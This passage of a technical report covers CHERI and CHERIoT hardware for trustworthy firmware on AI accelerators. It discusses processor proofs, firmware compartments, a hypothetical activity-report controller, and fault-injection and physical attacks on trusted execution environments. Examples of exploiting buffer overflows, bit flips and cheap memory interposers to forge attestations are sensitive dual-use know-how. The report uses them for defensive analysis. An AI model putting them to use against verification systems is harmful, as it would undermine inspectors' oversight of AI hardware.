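1. As an instruction leaves the execution stage, the checker calculates the result that Spec requires. It carries this result alongside the instruction and compares it with every change the circuit makes.
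2. It checks that the next instruction starts from the state in which the last one finished.
3. It checks that the core never stalls forever, so the comparisons keep happening.
4. It checks the address and data of each request the core sends to memory, and the number of requests.

Together, these results show that the core sends memory the sequence of reads and writes that the specification requires, however long it runs. Ploix and colleagues call this observational correctness.

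Most of the individual proofs use a method called *k*-induction. The checker first confirms that a property holds for the first *k* clock cycles after the core starts. It then confirms that whenever the property holds for *k* cycles in a row, it also holds in the next cycle. This second step includes runs that begin in states the core can never reach, which can cause false alarms. An engineer has to work out why each such state is impossible, prove that separately and run the check again.

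To save time, CHERIoT-Ibex stores the corrections used to decode a capability's compressed bounds next to the capability itself. One of the supporting proofs showed that these stored corrections are always right.

### The bugs in CHERIoT-Ibex

The work revealed around 30 bugs, nearly all in the circuits added for CHERI. At least four could have given a program more access than its capabilities allowed.

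One bug was in the bounds check. The circuit subtracted the size of an access from the capability's upper bound and compared the result with the requested address. If a program made a four-byte access through a capability whose upper bound was 0, the subtraction wrapped round to 2³² − 4, so almost every address passed the check. Another bug affected permissions, which CHERIoT also stores in compressed form. Removing a particular permission could leave a capability with more permissions than before.

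A third bug depended on timing. If a program jumped outside the bounds of its code, the core was supposed to raise an exception when memory responded to the request for the next instruction. If a hardware interrupt arrived first, the core saved the out-of-range address without checking whether the compressed bounds still decoded to the same values, so the bounds could change.

Ordinary testing would probably have found some of the 30 bugs, since the design was still at an early stage. Ploix and colleagues think it would have been unlikely to find many of the subtler ones, which appear only when several instructions interact. They also found a memory-protection bug in the original Ibex core, which has no CHERI features and which engineers had already tested extensively.

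### What the processor proof covers

The proof applies to the core's default settings and nearly all its instructions. It leaves out multiplication and division, debug mode, errors on the connection to memory, and some control registers and counters. It also assumes that memory responds within 10 clock cycles and that the core and the specification start in matching states. The researchers had to edit Microsoft's Sail specification to use it, so the proof is about the edited version. The core sometimes clears a tag that the specification would keep, which the researchers allowed because it can only reduce a program's access.

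Much of the work took place during university summers. Ploix, then an Oxford undergraduate, verified the individual instructions in 2023 and extended the result to whole sequences of memory operations in 2024. The paper had joined the separate results with an argument made by hand, which Ploix checked in 2025 using Lean, another theorem prover.

Outsiders can now repeat some of this work. lowRISC's *Open Source Correctness Proof for Ibex* describes a version of the proof for the original Ibex core that uses only open-source tools and finishes in under 45 minutes on a good computer. lowRISC also runs it automatically as part of the core's development. If a chip used an open design with a proof like this, an inspector could rerun the proof instead of relying on the designer's word.

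SCI's ICENI chips use the CHERIoT-Ibex core, according to CHERIoT, so the proof concerns a design that has been made into chips. The CHERI Alliance's *CHERIoT* records that the Alliance certified the core in March 2026 as an implementation of version 1.0 of the CHERIoT instruction set. Ploix says the formal work was central to the certification. But version 1.0 came out nine months after the paper, and a manufacturer may change the core's settings, so a buyer should ask which version of the core and specification the latest proof covers.

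### Gaps that further proofs could close

The most obvious gap is in larger cores. lowRISC is preparing a 64-bit core, CVA6-CHERI, as part of the COSMIC project, which runs from November 2025 to March 2028 (lowRISC, *CHERI-Mocha Secure Enclave*). By March 2026, Ploix and van der Maas had proved that the core writes the right results to its main registers for basic arithmetic, capability operations and jumps that don't raise exceptions (*COSMIC verification*, 2026). They had not yet verified memory accesses, exceptions, control registers or the program counter, which tracks the next instruction. They had found five bugs, including one that could produce wrong bounds. In summer 2026, OX-FV, a temporary research laboratory at Oxford, was also working to verify the core's multiplication, division and floating-point arithmetic.

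Morello's cores are harder still to verify because they can execute instructions out of order. In 2022, the Morello team described a proof of the hardware as beyond the state of the art. Arm's ISA-Formal method works on complex processors, including out-of-order ones. According to Ploix and colleagues, it gave only bounded proofs, which cover behaviour up to a fixed number of steps, and did not cover exceptions or memory management. A complete proof for a large core is possible in principle but would take a great deal of skilled work. AI systems that write proofs may reduce that work.

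A chip also contains much more than its processor cores. The CHERIoT-Ibex proof assumes that any tagged capability arriving from memory is well formed. A faulty device that writes directly to memory, or a second core with a bug, could break this assumption. The Morello theorem leaves out the interrupt controller and covers only one core at a time, although the chip has four. Proofs could cover these parts too if someone first wrote precise specifications for them.

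Software is another gap that proof can help close. Rosemeyer (2025), in *Formal Verification of Capability-Safety in the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, worked on proofs about compiled code running on the core. *Cerisier* (2026) presents a logic for proving properties of attested programs on an idealised capability machine. lowRISC plans to formally verify both hardware and software in the second stage of its *COSMIC Project*.

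### Timing and power use

An instruction set specification does not define how long instructions take, so a processor can match it and still have timing side channels. *VeriCHERI* (2024) found one in CHERIoT-Ibex, along with two other security bugs. By timing operations, an attacker could in principle learn a little about any word in memory, including words they had no capability to read. The weakness resembles Meltdown, a flaw disclosed in 2018 that affected many commercial processors.

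Proofs about the circuit itself can close part of this gap. VeriCHERI aims to prove confidentiality on the register-transfer-level (RTL) description of the circuit, which includes timing (Mueller, 2025). *SCHERI* (2026) addresses speculative execution, but its proofs concern a mathematical model of the hardware. They apply to CHERI under a constant-time policy, the usual rule that a program's secrets must not affect its timing.

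Power use and radio emissions can also reveal secrets. They depend on the physical chip as well as its RTL, so engineers have to measure them in a laboratory.

### From circuit design to silicon

Software converts the finished RTL into a network of logic gates and then into a physical layout. Chip designers routinely use equivalence checkers to prove that the gates still do what the RTL describes, so proof can extend beyond the processor designs discussed here to the gates generated from them.

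Formal proof cannot extend to the factory, so the last step, from approved layout to finished chip, depends on testing and inspection. Production tests are good at finding accidental defects, such as a broken wire, but they may miss a deliberately added circuit that becomes active only after a rare sequence of inputs. Inspectors could look for such a circuit by comparing detailed images of sample chips with the approved layout, but they would still need a reason to believe that the other chips were the same.

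## Using CHERI to make firmware trustworthy

An attestation identifies the firmware that a device loaded at start-up, but it does not show whether that firmware has bugs or whether anyone has exploited them since. Suppose a server starts at 9:00 with approved firmware that contains an unnoticed buffer overflow, and at 9:05 an attacker uses the bug to take over the running firmware. If a verifier asks for an attestation at 9:10, the server signs the hash it stored at 9:00, which belongs to an approved version.

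Hashing the code again at 9:10 might not help either, because code-reuse attacks leave the code unchanged. *Secure Rewind and Discard on Arm Morello* (Ruchlejmer, 2024) describes these attacks, in which an attacker changes return addresses so that a program runs its own functions in ways its developers never intended.

### Firmware in a server

A typical server runs firmware in at least four places:

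- Boot code runs on the main processor when the power comes on. It sets up the memory and devices and then starts the operating system.
- The management controller is a small separate computer on the motherboard. Administrators use it to restart the server, read its sensors and update firmware over a network, even when the main processor is off.
- The security processor holds keys, checks or records other firmware, and signs attestations. It may be a separate chip or part of a larger one.
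- Device controllers run inside network cards, drives and AI accelerators. Many of them can read and write the server's main memory directly.

Each of these processors would need CHERI separately. Arm has not turned Morello, its server-class CHERI chip, into a product, but the smaller processors are easier to replace. Security processors and many device controllers run a small, fixed set of programs, which suits CHERIoT. Management controllers often run Linux and would need a larger core.

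The security processor is a sensible place to start. It signs the attestations, so a flaw there undermines reports about all the other firmware.

### The CHERIoT platform

CHERIoT combines a processor design with a small operating system, CHERIoT RTOS, which Amar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CHERIoT RTOS*, describe in detail. The processor has no virtual memory, so capabilities are the only barrier between one part of the firmware and another. Four components make up the trusted core:

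| Component | Job | Size | What a flaw could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loader | Creates the first capabilities at start-up | 1,900 lines | Everything |
| Switcher | Moves between compartments and threads | 355 instructions | Registers and stacks of all threads |
| Allocator | Hands out and reclaims heap memory | 3,100 lines | Data on the heap |
| Scheduler | Chooses which thread runs next | 1,600 lines | Whether programs get to run |

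Only the loader can access all of memory, and the system erases the loader before any other program starts. An attacker who took over one of the remaining three would still not control the whole device.

The rest of the firmware is divided into compartments, each with its own code, data and an import table listing everything outside the compartment that it may use. Calls between compartments go through the switcher, which keeps return addresses in memory that no compartment can read. It also clears unused registers and wipes the shared stack on each call and return, so neither compartment can obtain data or capabilities that the other left behind.

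A compartment that shares a pointer can restrict everything reachable through it. The compartment can remove one permission to make all of that data read-only for the recipient, and another to stop the recipient from keeping any pointers in it after the call ends.

CHERIoT also blocks access to freed memory sooner than CheriBSD. As in CheriBSD, the allocator marks freed memory in a bitmap, which in CHERIoT has one bit for every eight bytes. But the CHERIoT processor checks the bitmap every time it loads a capability from memory, without waiting for a sweep, so old pointers stop working as soon as free() returns. A separate circuit sweeps memory in the background so that the allocator can eventually reuse the space. On a 250 MHz chip, sweeping one mebibyte takes about 1.5 milliseconds. The allocator also fills freed memory with zeros.

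### What an auditor can check before the firmware runs

Developers fix the set of compartments when they build the firmware. At start-up, a compartment has access to things outside itself only through its import table. The linker, the tool that joins the compiled parts into one image, writes a report of all these imports. The entry for a device lists its address range and whether the compartment may read or write those addresses.

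An auditor can then write rules in a policy language called Rego and have a program check the report against them. *CHERIoT Audit* (Chisnall, 2025) gives several examples. One rule allows only the compartment for encrypted connections to send data over the network's main protocol, TCP. Another reserves a hardware timer for the scheduler, and a third allows only the time-setting compartment to change the stored time. The auditor can also query the report, for example to find out which internet servers each compartment may contact. In Chisnall's sample firmware, the time-setting compartment may contact a single named time server.

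The auditor does not need the source code of every compartment, which helps when a supplier provides only compiled code. Amar and colleagues apply the method to a backdoor discovered in 2024 in liblzma, a compression library. Someone had gained a trusted position in the project and hidden code that interfered with secure logins on some Linux systems. On CHERIoT, a compression compartment could not reach the encryption library's memory. If a new version began to call the network, the build report would list the call, and a simple rule would reject it.

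The build report does not show whether a compartment uses its access properly. CHERIoT (2026) says the platform also does not automatically prevent missing authorisation, which ranked fourth in a 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. The platform's operating system does encourage programmers to require a capability as proof of permission. The build report also cannot list new capabilities that compartments pass to each other while running.

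### Proofs about compartments

Formal proof can cover some of what happens at run time. *Griotte* (Rousseau, Georges and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trusted compartment, K, with two variables, *b* and *c*. K gives an untrusted compartment, B, a pointer to *b*. After B returns, K stores 42 in *b* and gives another untrusted compartment, C, a pointer to *c*. The proof shows that *b* still holds 42 when C returns, whatever code B and C contain.

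This works only because B and C cannot call each other. If they could, B might pass its pointer to C, which could then change *b*. An auditor could confirm that they cannot call each other by checking the compartments' imports in the build report.

In a second example, K calls B and lends it a pointer that B may use only during that call. K later calls B again without sharing anything. Rousseau and colleagues prove that B cannot change K's data during the second call. The capability rules prevent B from saving the pointer anywhere except on the stack, and the switcher wipes the stack when B returns.

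To reach these results, the researchers wrote a specification for the switcher and proved that their version of the switcher meets it. They can verify each trusted compartment separately, while assuming that unknown code will do anything its capabilities allow. For a device that signs reports, a developer could therefore prove properties of the signing code without verifying the much larger network code. The Rocq theorem prover checked all the proofs.

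The theorems apply to an idealised version of CHERIoT, whose switcher has around 150 lines of assembly code, compared with 355 instructions in the real one. Rousseau and colleagues also ran their examples on the Sonata board, which suggests that the model is realistic but does not extend the proof to the real switcher. Amar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work to verify the real components was under way. *Rigorous Hardware-Software Codesign for Secure Compartmentalization on Embedded Devices* (Vijayaraghavan, 2025) outlines an effort to verify CHERIoT hardware and software together, along with early work on a cheap trusted execution environment.

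### Size and speed

CHERIoT RTOS needs 25.9 KB for code and 3.7 KB for data. With encrypted networking, the code grows to 151.8 KB. Each extra compartment adds only 83 bytes, so developers have little reason to put unrelated functions in the same compartment to save memory. Amar and colleagues built a complete test device with 13 compartments, a network connection and a JavaScript interpreter, and it used 243 KB.

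CHERI's extra circuits take up little space on a chip. *CHERI Mocha* (Orensanz Martinez, 2026) reports that the basic Ibex core is equivalent to 57,000 logic gates. Conventional memory protection raises this to 81,000, and CHERIoT to 90,000, so the CHERIoT core is about 11% larger than the conventionally protected one. Amar and colleagues put the difference at only 4.5%, probably because they compared different configurations. The core is a small part of the chip, and *Sonata* (van der Maas, 2025) estimates that CHERI adds 1% to the area of the whole chip, compared with 0.6% for conventional protection.

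The effect on speed is larger, with an overhead of about 21% on CoreMark, a standard processor test. Roughly eight percentage points came from checking for freed memory, and another eight from a memory connection so narrow that loading one capability takes two reads. A designer could widen the connection, but that would use more chip area.

Calling an empty function in another compartment took 209 processor cycles, compared with six for an ordinary function call. In the worst case Amar and colleagues measured, the switcher had to wipe a full kibibyte of stack for both sides, and the call took 1,284 cycles. SCI's ICENI chip runs at up to 250 MHz, according to CHERIoT. At that speed, even the slowest call would take about five microseconds, which would hardly affect a controller that signs one report a second.

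Existing security code can be easy to port to CHERI. Amar and colleagues ported the reference software for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip that stores keys and signs records of measured boot. The software's 60,000 lines needed fewer than ten lines of changes, plus one annotation to put it in its own compartment. A 25,000-line network library also ran with almost no changes, but the team wrote another 1,700 lines so that it could serve callers that do not trust each other and restart after a fault.

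### CHERI in security processors

OpenTitan, the open-source root of trust that lowRISC oversees, comes in two main forms. Earl Grey is a separate chip, already used in Chromebooks, and Darjeeling is a design that manufacturers can build into a larger chip. CHERI is due to be added to OpenTitan in two ways.

lowRISC and Capabilities Limited launched the publicly funded COSMIC project to develop a secure enclave, an isolated part of a larger chip that protects keys and other sensitive data even if the main operating system is compromised (lowRISC, 2025). The design starts from Darjeeling and adds the CVA6-CHERI core. lowRISC also plans to run two cores in lockstep, with both executing the same instructions, so that the hardware can detect a fault in either one.

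The first version of the design, CHERI Mocha, came out in March 2026. lowRISC's *CHERI Mocha memory safe compute subsystem is now open* (2026) warned that completing and formally verifying the design would take significant effort, and invited partners to help turn it into a chip. A second version can start Linux on an FPGA and includes a circuit that checks the integrity of the boot firmware, though its support for Linux drivers is limited, according to lowRISC's *A Linux-capable secure enclave chip design with CHERI*. A large multinational company, which lowRISC does not name, is paying for its own study of two possible uses.

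The other route is a successor to Earl Grey. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026) announced it in July, along with its support for cryptography that should resist quantum computers. Finney's *The leading Root-of-Trust now integrates CHERI security technology* says it will use a CHERIoT version of the Ibex core. This is a smaller technical step than COSMIC, because SCI has already made chips with a CHERIoT-Ibex core.

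Microsoft has shown interest in the same use. According to a 2023 CHERIoT poster, the company was considering CHERIoT-Ibex for its own products. In UKRI's announcement of the recent hardware awards, Microsoft's Dana Huang said the company had released CHERIoT, and later a faster core called Kudu, to improve "security processors and embedded ecosystems". She did not name a Microsoft product that uses either.

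| Design | Has CHERI? | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan Earl Grey | No | In Chromebooks |
| SCI's ICENI | Yes, CHERIoT-Ibex | First chips made |
| CHERI Mocha | Yes, CVA6-CHERI | Runs on an FPGA; project continues to 2028 |
| OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 | Yes, CHERIoT-Ibex | Announced on a roadmap |
| Microsoft security processors | Not stated | Interest, but no named product |

The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) found that most adoption in the wider market was still limited to evaluation, prototypes and early pilots.

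### A controller that signs activity reports

Suppose a data centre's owner must give an inspector a quarterly report on each AI accelerator. A small controller in the server reads a counter that records how long the accelerator has been busy, and signs the figure with a private key. The inspector requests a report by sending a message with a fresh random number and a label of up to 32 bytes. The controller's parser copies the label into a 32-byte buffer without checking that it fits. The owner, who wants to hide some of the accelerator's work, discovers this bug.

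On an ordinary controller, the owner sends a 200-byte label. The extra bytes overwrite a return address, which lets the owner take control of the firmware. The owner can then copy the private key and use it on a laptop to sign any figure. Some controllers keep the key in a separate circuit that signs data but never reveals the key, but the owner can still have that circuit sign a false figure. Either way, the inspector receives a valid signature and an attestation that lists approved firmware.

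Many compilers can add a stack canary, a random value after the buffer that the program checks before it uses the return address. This would probably detect the attack, but only after the overflow had corrupted memory, and an attacker who learned the value could write it back.

On a CHERI controller, the 33rd byte causes an exception before it changes anything. The key is safe, but the controller may stop working unless its developers have planned for recovery. When Ruchlejmer typed too many characters into a small test program on Morello, the processor stopped the program in the same way. Language models have begun to find bugs of this general kind in widely used software. The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* discusses one from 2026.

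Separate compartments add a second layer of protection. The parser handles messages, while a signer holds the key and has read-only access to the counter. The parser can call only one function in the signer, passing it the random number and the label. The signer reads the counter itself, because if it accepted a figure from the parser, anyone who controlled the parser could get a false report signed without seeing the key. Before approving the firmware, the inspector uses the build report to check that only the signer can reach the key and the counter, and that the parser has no other way into the signer.

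An overlong label now stops only the parser, which an error handler can restart. Amar and colleagues tested this kind of recovery by planting a bug in their device's network software. The compartment restarted in 0.27 seconds, and the device took another 12 seconds to reconnect to its server.

The separation also limits the damage from bugs that CHERI does not detect. If a logic error gave the owner full control of the parser, they could delay or discard requests but could not read the key or change the signed figure. They also could not pass off an old report as new, because the signature covers the inspector's random number. These protections assume that the trusted core works correctly and that the owner attacks only through software, since physical attacks on the chip are outside CHERIoT's threat model.

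The owner can still prevent reports from arriving. They can send the bad message repeatedly, so that the parser spends all its time restarting, and Amar and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot stop this. The owner could also unplug the controller. An agreement would therefore need a rule about missing reports, because otherwise an owner with something to hide could send none.

### A wrong counter and a dishonest maker

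A controller can under-report an accelerator's use even if the owner never attacks it. Suppose its counter records active time in milliseconds as a 32-bit number. The largest value it can hold is 4,294,967,295, so it returns to zero after about 49.7 days of continuous work. An accelerator that runs without a break for a 90-day quarter will appear to have been busy for only 40.3 days.

The signer reads this figure from the right place and signs it with the genuine key. No memory access goes out of bounds and no compartment exceeds its permissions, so CHERI has nothing to detect. A test that ran the counter past its limit would reveal the error. So would a formal proof, but only if the specification required the report to give the quarter's total activity. If the specification required only that the report match the counter's current value, the faulty controller would satisfy it.

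The other failure is deliberately harmful firmware. Suppose the controller's maker, perhaps on its government's orders, releases an update that makes the firmware halve every figure before signing it. The maker signs the update with its usual key, so secure boot accepts it, and the attestation gives a hash that is on the maker's list of approved versions. The build report may be unchanged, because the firmware's signer already had access to both the counter and the key used to sign the figures. An audit of imports would expose the change only if the harmful code needed new access, as it would if the parser were changed to use that key.

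To catch this update, the inspector would have to read the signer's source code, build the firmware and compare its hash with the one in the attestation. With CHERIoT, the inspector would need to read only the signer, the trusted core of about 6,600 lines and 355 instructions, and any other code that runs inside the signer's compartment. The maker could supply the parser and the network software in compiled form, since neither can access the key or the counter.

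Amar and colleagues also suggest that two organisations could each check a firmware image against their own rules before signing it. If the controller accepted only firmware signed by both the maker and the inspector, the maker could not release the altered version alone. The inspector would still need to trust the compiler that built the signer and the trusted core, because a doctored compiler could add the halving to the compiled program even if the source code looked correct.

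## Physical attacks by the owner of the chip

An owner who cannot take over a controller by sending it messages can attack the chip itself. They can disturb its power supply, chill it, measure its radio emissions, or open the package and probe the circuits. CHERI's designers do not claim to stop any of this. Watson, Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Arm Morello Programme*, list three kinds of attack that Morello is "neither intended to nor expected to resist":

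- side-channel attacks and attacks on speculative execution;
- Rowhammer and similar techniques, which flip bits in memory by disturbing neighbouring cells;
- analogue attacks, such as glitching the power supply or picking up radio signals from the chip.

Arm did not design the Neoverse N1, the processor it adapted for Morello, to withstand physical attacks, and CHERI research concentrates on software vulnerabilities.

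### CHERI under injected faults

Schreyer tested how hardware errors affect CHERI's protection. The study, a master's thesis at the Swedish university KTH with the telecoms company Ericsson, appears to be the first such experiment. Schreyer modified QEMU, a program that imitates a processor, to produce a chosen fault on command. The emulated 64-bit CHERI processor ran CheriBSD and pure-capability test programs, most of them with a deliberate memory-safety bug.

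The experiments used two kinds of fault. In a bit flip, one stored bit changes and stays wrong until something overwrites it. In a skipped check, the processor writes to memory without first checking the capability.

| What the attack tried to do | Faults needed | Protection defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Make an invalid pointer valid | 1 | Tag |
| Write past the end of a buffer | 1 | Bounds |
| Redirect the program without a valid capability for the target | 2 | Bounds and tag |
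| Redirect the program with a valid capability for the target | 1 | Bounds |
| Redirect the program by skipping checks | 1 or more | The check itself |
| Change a variable that controls access | 1 | Bounds |
| Change such a variable by skipping checks | 1 or more | The check itself |
| Use freed memory after its reuse | 1 | Revocation bitmap |
| Carry out a known multi-step attack on a file server | Failed | None |

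Eight of the nine attacks succeeded. The ninth was originally written for 32-bit machines. Capabilities on a 64-bit machine are four times the size of 32-bit pointers, so the malicious data no longer fitted in the space available. Schreyer did not complete a version for 32-bit CHERI, which would have needed a separate fault to restore each of at least eight tags.

The tag and the bounds were the weakest parts of a capability, because the processor accepts whatever values are stored there. For example, the 64-byte buffer for a user name has an upper bound of 0x1040. Changing a single bit turns that bound into 0x10C0, and the capability then covers 192 bytes. The new value is a valid bound, so the processor enforces it without detecting the change. The revocation bitmap, which lies outside the capability, was just as fragile. If the bit for a freed block is wrong when the sweep runs, old pointers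 to that block remain valid and the allocator still reuses the memory.

Each fault defeated only the protection it hit, so programs still could not, for example, widen a capability with ordinary instructions. On a processor without CHERI, an attacker could exploit the same memory-safety bugs without injecting any faults, so CHERI makes the attack harder.

These fault counts are minimums, because the emulator placed every fault perfectly, whereas real equipment may miss the target bit or change its neighbours too. Schreyer also switched off the random placement of programs in memory, assumed that the attacker knew the software in detail, and did not test compartments. But the owner of a chip is well placed to meet such assumptions, since they can practise on spare copies and restart the chip after every failure. The most precise tool Schreyer discusses, a focused ion beam, costs over $100,000,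 which a state could easily afford. The emulator tests cannot establish how long a laboratory would need to attack a real CHERI chip.

The thesis proposes several countermeasures but does not test them:

- Memory with error-correcting codes (ECC) could repair single flipped bits in the tags and the revocation bitmap. A second copy of either would at least reveal a mismatch.
- A cryptographic checksum over each capability could expose changes to its bounds or permissions.
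- Two circuits could perform the same check and compare results, much as lowRISC plans to do with its lockstep cores. Software could also add a separate check of its own.
- Sensors could watch for abnormal voltages and clock signals, and protective coatings could make the chip harder to open.
- Compartments could limit the damage from a fault that succeeds.

Error correction (ECC) does not stop every Rowhammer attack. GPUThor, which The Hacker News (2026) reported in August, defeated ECC on an Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card and gave the attackers full control of the host computer.

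### Side channels

A chip that works exactly as designed may still leak a secret through side channels, such as its power use or radio emissions. When a controller signs a report with its private key, these may vary slightly with the key's bits. CHERI has no effect on this leakage. A common defence is masking, which splits the key into random-looking parts so that measuring any one of them reveals nothing useful.

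Some side-channel attacks don't require a laboratory. *SKYFALL* describes one on AMD processors, in which software that controls the server recovers data from protected virtual machines. AMD gave the flaw a CVE number, but it classed another set of techniques, described in *TDXRay*, as known, documented and out of scope.

### Cheap attacks on trusted execution environments

The best evidence of what determined owners can do comes from commercial TEEs for servers, which encrypt the data they keep in memory. Researchers have repeatedly defeated this protection with inexpensive equipment. Examples include BadRAM (ITPro, *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*) and Battering RAM (SecurityWeek). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) each describe a more recent attack that works on DDR5,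 the type of memory in current servers.

| Attack | Systems affected | Outcome | Approximate equipment cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | AMD | Fake attestations; backdoors in protected virtual machines | Under $10 | ITPro |
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD, with older DDR4 memory | Theft of secrets from protected memory | $50 | SecurityWeek |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD | Theft of Intel attestation keys and of signing keys on AMD | Under $1,000 | Chuang and colleagues |
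| DDRop | Intel and AMD | Forged attestations and access to protected memory on Intel | $159 | De Meulemeester and colleagues |

Before TEE.fail, the usual estimate for equipment of this kind was around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign reports for software running without protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running GPU workloads outside any TEE, by presenting an attestation from a different computer. The forged Intel report made the borrowed attestation look genuine, so they did not need to extract a key from the Nvidia chip.

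DDRop is more troubling in that it can forge an attestation without stealing the key. The attacker changes the record of what a virtual machine loaded, and the genuine Intel firmware then signs the false record. Keeping the key inside the chip therefore does not prevent the attack. The attacker needs only one brief visit to the machine to install a small device, and can do the rest through software. Earlier DDR5 attacks had to slow the memory down, which an operator might notice, but DDRop runs it at full speed. Intel offers a stronger memory-integrity mode that blocks some of the attack's effects, but not the forged attestation.

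These weaknesses exist partly because Intel weakened its memory encryption in order to protect more memory. Its earlier TEE for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 MB, while the server version can protect up to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot correct the encryption with an update, so processors already in use will remain vulnerable.

The manufacturers do not regard this as a failure of their products. Intel's announcement about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because such attacks are out of scope, and it took the same position in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

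Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for ordinary cloud customers. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that the attacks require somebody to install a device on the machine, which is harder in a guarded data centre. But Flashbots' *Zero Trust Execution Environments* notes that this exclusion makes the cloud provider a trusted party. Under an AI agreement, the data centre's guards may work for the party being inspected.

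### Defences against tampering

Tamper resistance makes an attack difficult, tamper evidence leaves visible traces of it, and tamper response makes the device react, usually by erasing its keys.

A tamper-responding enclosure surrounds the sensitive parts with a fine mesh of wires or other sensors. If somebody cuts or drills through it, the device erases its keys before the intruder can reach them. Smart cards already have such meshes and sensors, according to Flashbots, but are far too slow to do a server's work. The device also needs its own battery to detect an intruder while the power is off.

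According to the hardware blog bunnie studios, erasing secrets suits military equipment, whose owners would rather lose a secret than have an enemy read it, but not a bank card, whose owner still needs access to the money. An inspector's signing key is closer to the military case. Erasing it means replacing the chip and investigating the loss, whereas a stolen key could be used to produce false reports for years. The chip's owner may be less happy with this, since a false alarm would erase the key just as an attack would.

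More powerful chips with built-in protection are on the way. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* carries AMD's November 2026 announcement of a chip with a second piece of silicon bonded over its back. This layer detects physical attacks, and the chip will not start if anyone removes or damages the layer. AMD expects to ship samples in the second half of 2027. The product is for embedded systems, not large data-centre accelerators, but it shows that a manufacturer can design for this threat when customers ask.

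Another defence is to avoid storing the key. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that turns a chip's unique physical characteristics into a number. For example, some memory cells consistently start at 0 when the power comes on and others at 1, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. Heat and voltage change a few of the bits each time, so the chip applies error correction before deriving its key. Bellemare (2024) explains in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* that probing most PUFs should destroy the pattern, and that the manufacturer cannot choose or predict a PUF's output. A PUF may therefore also reduce the risk that the manufacturer has kept a copy of the key.

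PUFs that generate a single key are already common in small connected devices. Others, which respond to many different challenges, have proved vulnerable to machine learning that predicts their responses. Even a perfect PUF protects the key mainly while the chip is off, because side channels can reveal the key once the chip has derived it and is using it. A PUF would also not stop an attack like DDRop, in which the chip signs a false record with the right key.

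Manufacturers can also build chips so that outsiders can inspect them. A post on bunnie studios describes a security chip planned by Cramium, a start-up that the post's author advises. Cramium intended to publish the circuit descriptions of the parts that handle security. An outsider could then feed random data to the real chip and to a simulation of the published design, and look for differences. They could also run part of the chip faster and faster until it failed, since an added circuit might change the speed at which it fails. These tests limit what the factory could hide, but they cannot prove that it added nothing.

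Some of Cramium's design would stay closed, including the connections between the chip's main parts and the detailed layouts used in the factory. Outsiders can check a chip down to its layout only if it is made with an older manufacturing process, whose larger features make the chip bigger and slower. The post estimates that a fully checkable security chip might sell for $200, compared with $5 for a mostly checkable one. That price would be too high for most consumer products but might be acceptable for a controller attached to a much more expensive AI accelerator.

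### Whether it is enough to detect tampering

No enclosure will resist a well-equipped state forever, but an inspector may not need one that does. A hospital that uses a TEE must prevent the theft of its records, because detecting the theft does not make them private again. An inspector only needs detection to be likely enough to deter the owner from cheating. The device can therefore be cheaper, as long as opening it leaves a mark that the owner cannot remove.

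Random checks make this more practical, because the inspector does not have to examine every machine. If the owner has tampered with a fraction *f* of the machines, and the inspector examines *n* chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one is roughly:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

Suppose a site has 10,000 machines and the owner has tampered with 100 of them. Examining 300 machines at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that was altered. If each examination detects tampering only half the time, the chance is still 78%. But if the owner has altered only ten machines, the chance falls to 26%, even with perfect examinations. Sampling works best against large-scale cheating, which is also what inspectors enforcing an agreement on AI training would most need to catch.

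This depends on each chip signing only for itself. In the TEE.fail attack, a key taken from one machine could sign reports for others, so an owner might need to tamper only once. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from listed processors at known, secure locations. If the inspector also limited each key to reporting its own chip's activity, an owner could hide much less with a single stolen key.

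Secure firmware also matters more under this approach, because an owner who exploits a software bug leaves no scratches or broken seals for an inspector to find. CHERI can help by blocking such exploits, which forces the owner to attack the hardware and leave physical evidence.

Inspectors cannot see a broken seal if they cannot enter the building that contains it, and attestation is a poor substitute for a visit. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an attestation contains no evidence that the surroundings prevent physical attacks. An attestation also does not reliably establish where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers tried seven ways of tying an attestation to a network connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to another machine.

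*Proof of Cloud* proposes that the cloud provider sign a statement that the machine is in its data centre. This helps a customer who trusts the provider, but not an inspector who doesn't.

The owner could instead send randomly chosen chips to an outside laboratory, which could use a PUF to confirm that it had received the right ones. The laboratory might find that somebody had opened a chip's package, but it would not find a device like DDRop's, which sits between the processor and its memory and would stay behind in the server. To find such a device, the laboratory would need the whole machine. Even then, the owner could probably remove the device first, since it takes only minutes to install, unless a seal showed that the machine had been opened.

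Tamper response is a partial exception, because an inspector can notice remotely that a chip has erased its key and stopped sending reports. But the sensors would have to surround every connection worth attacking, including those to memory, and someone the inspector trusts would have to confirm that the enclosure was intact when it went into service.

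## Safeguarded AI: machine-checked proofs for critical systems

Tamper-resistant packaging protects a chip but does not prevent errors in its software. Formal proof can rule out many of those errors, but it takes skilled people a long time. The Morello proof took about five person-years, including preparation and testing. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to have AI write such proofs much faster and for much larger systems.

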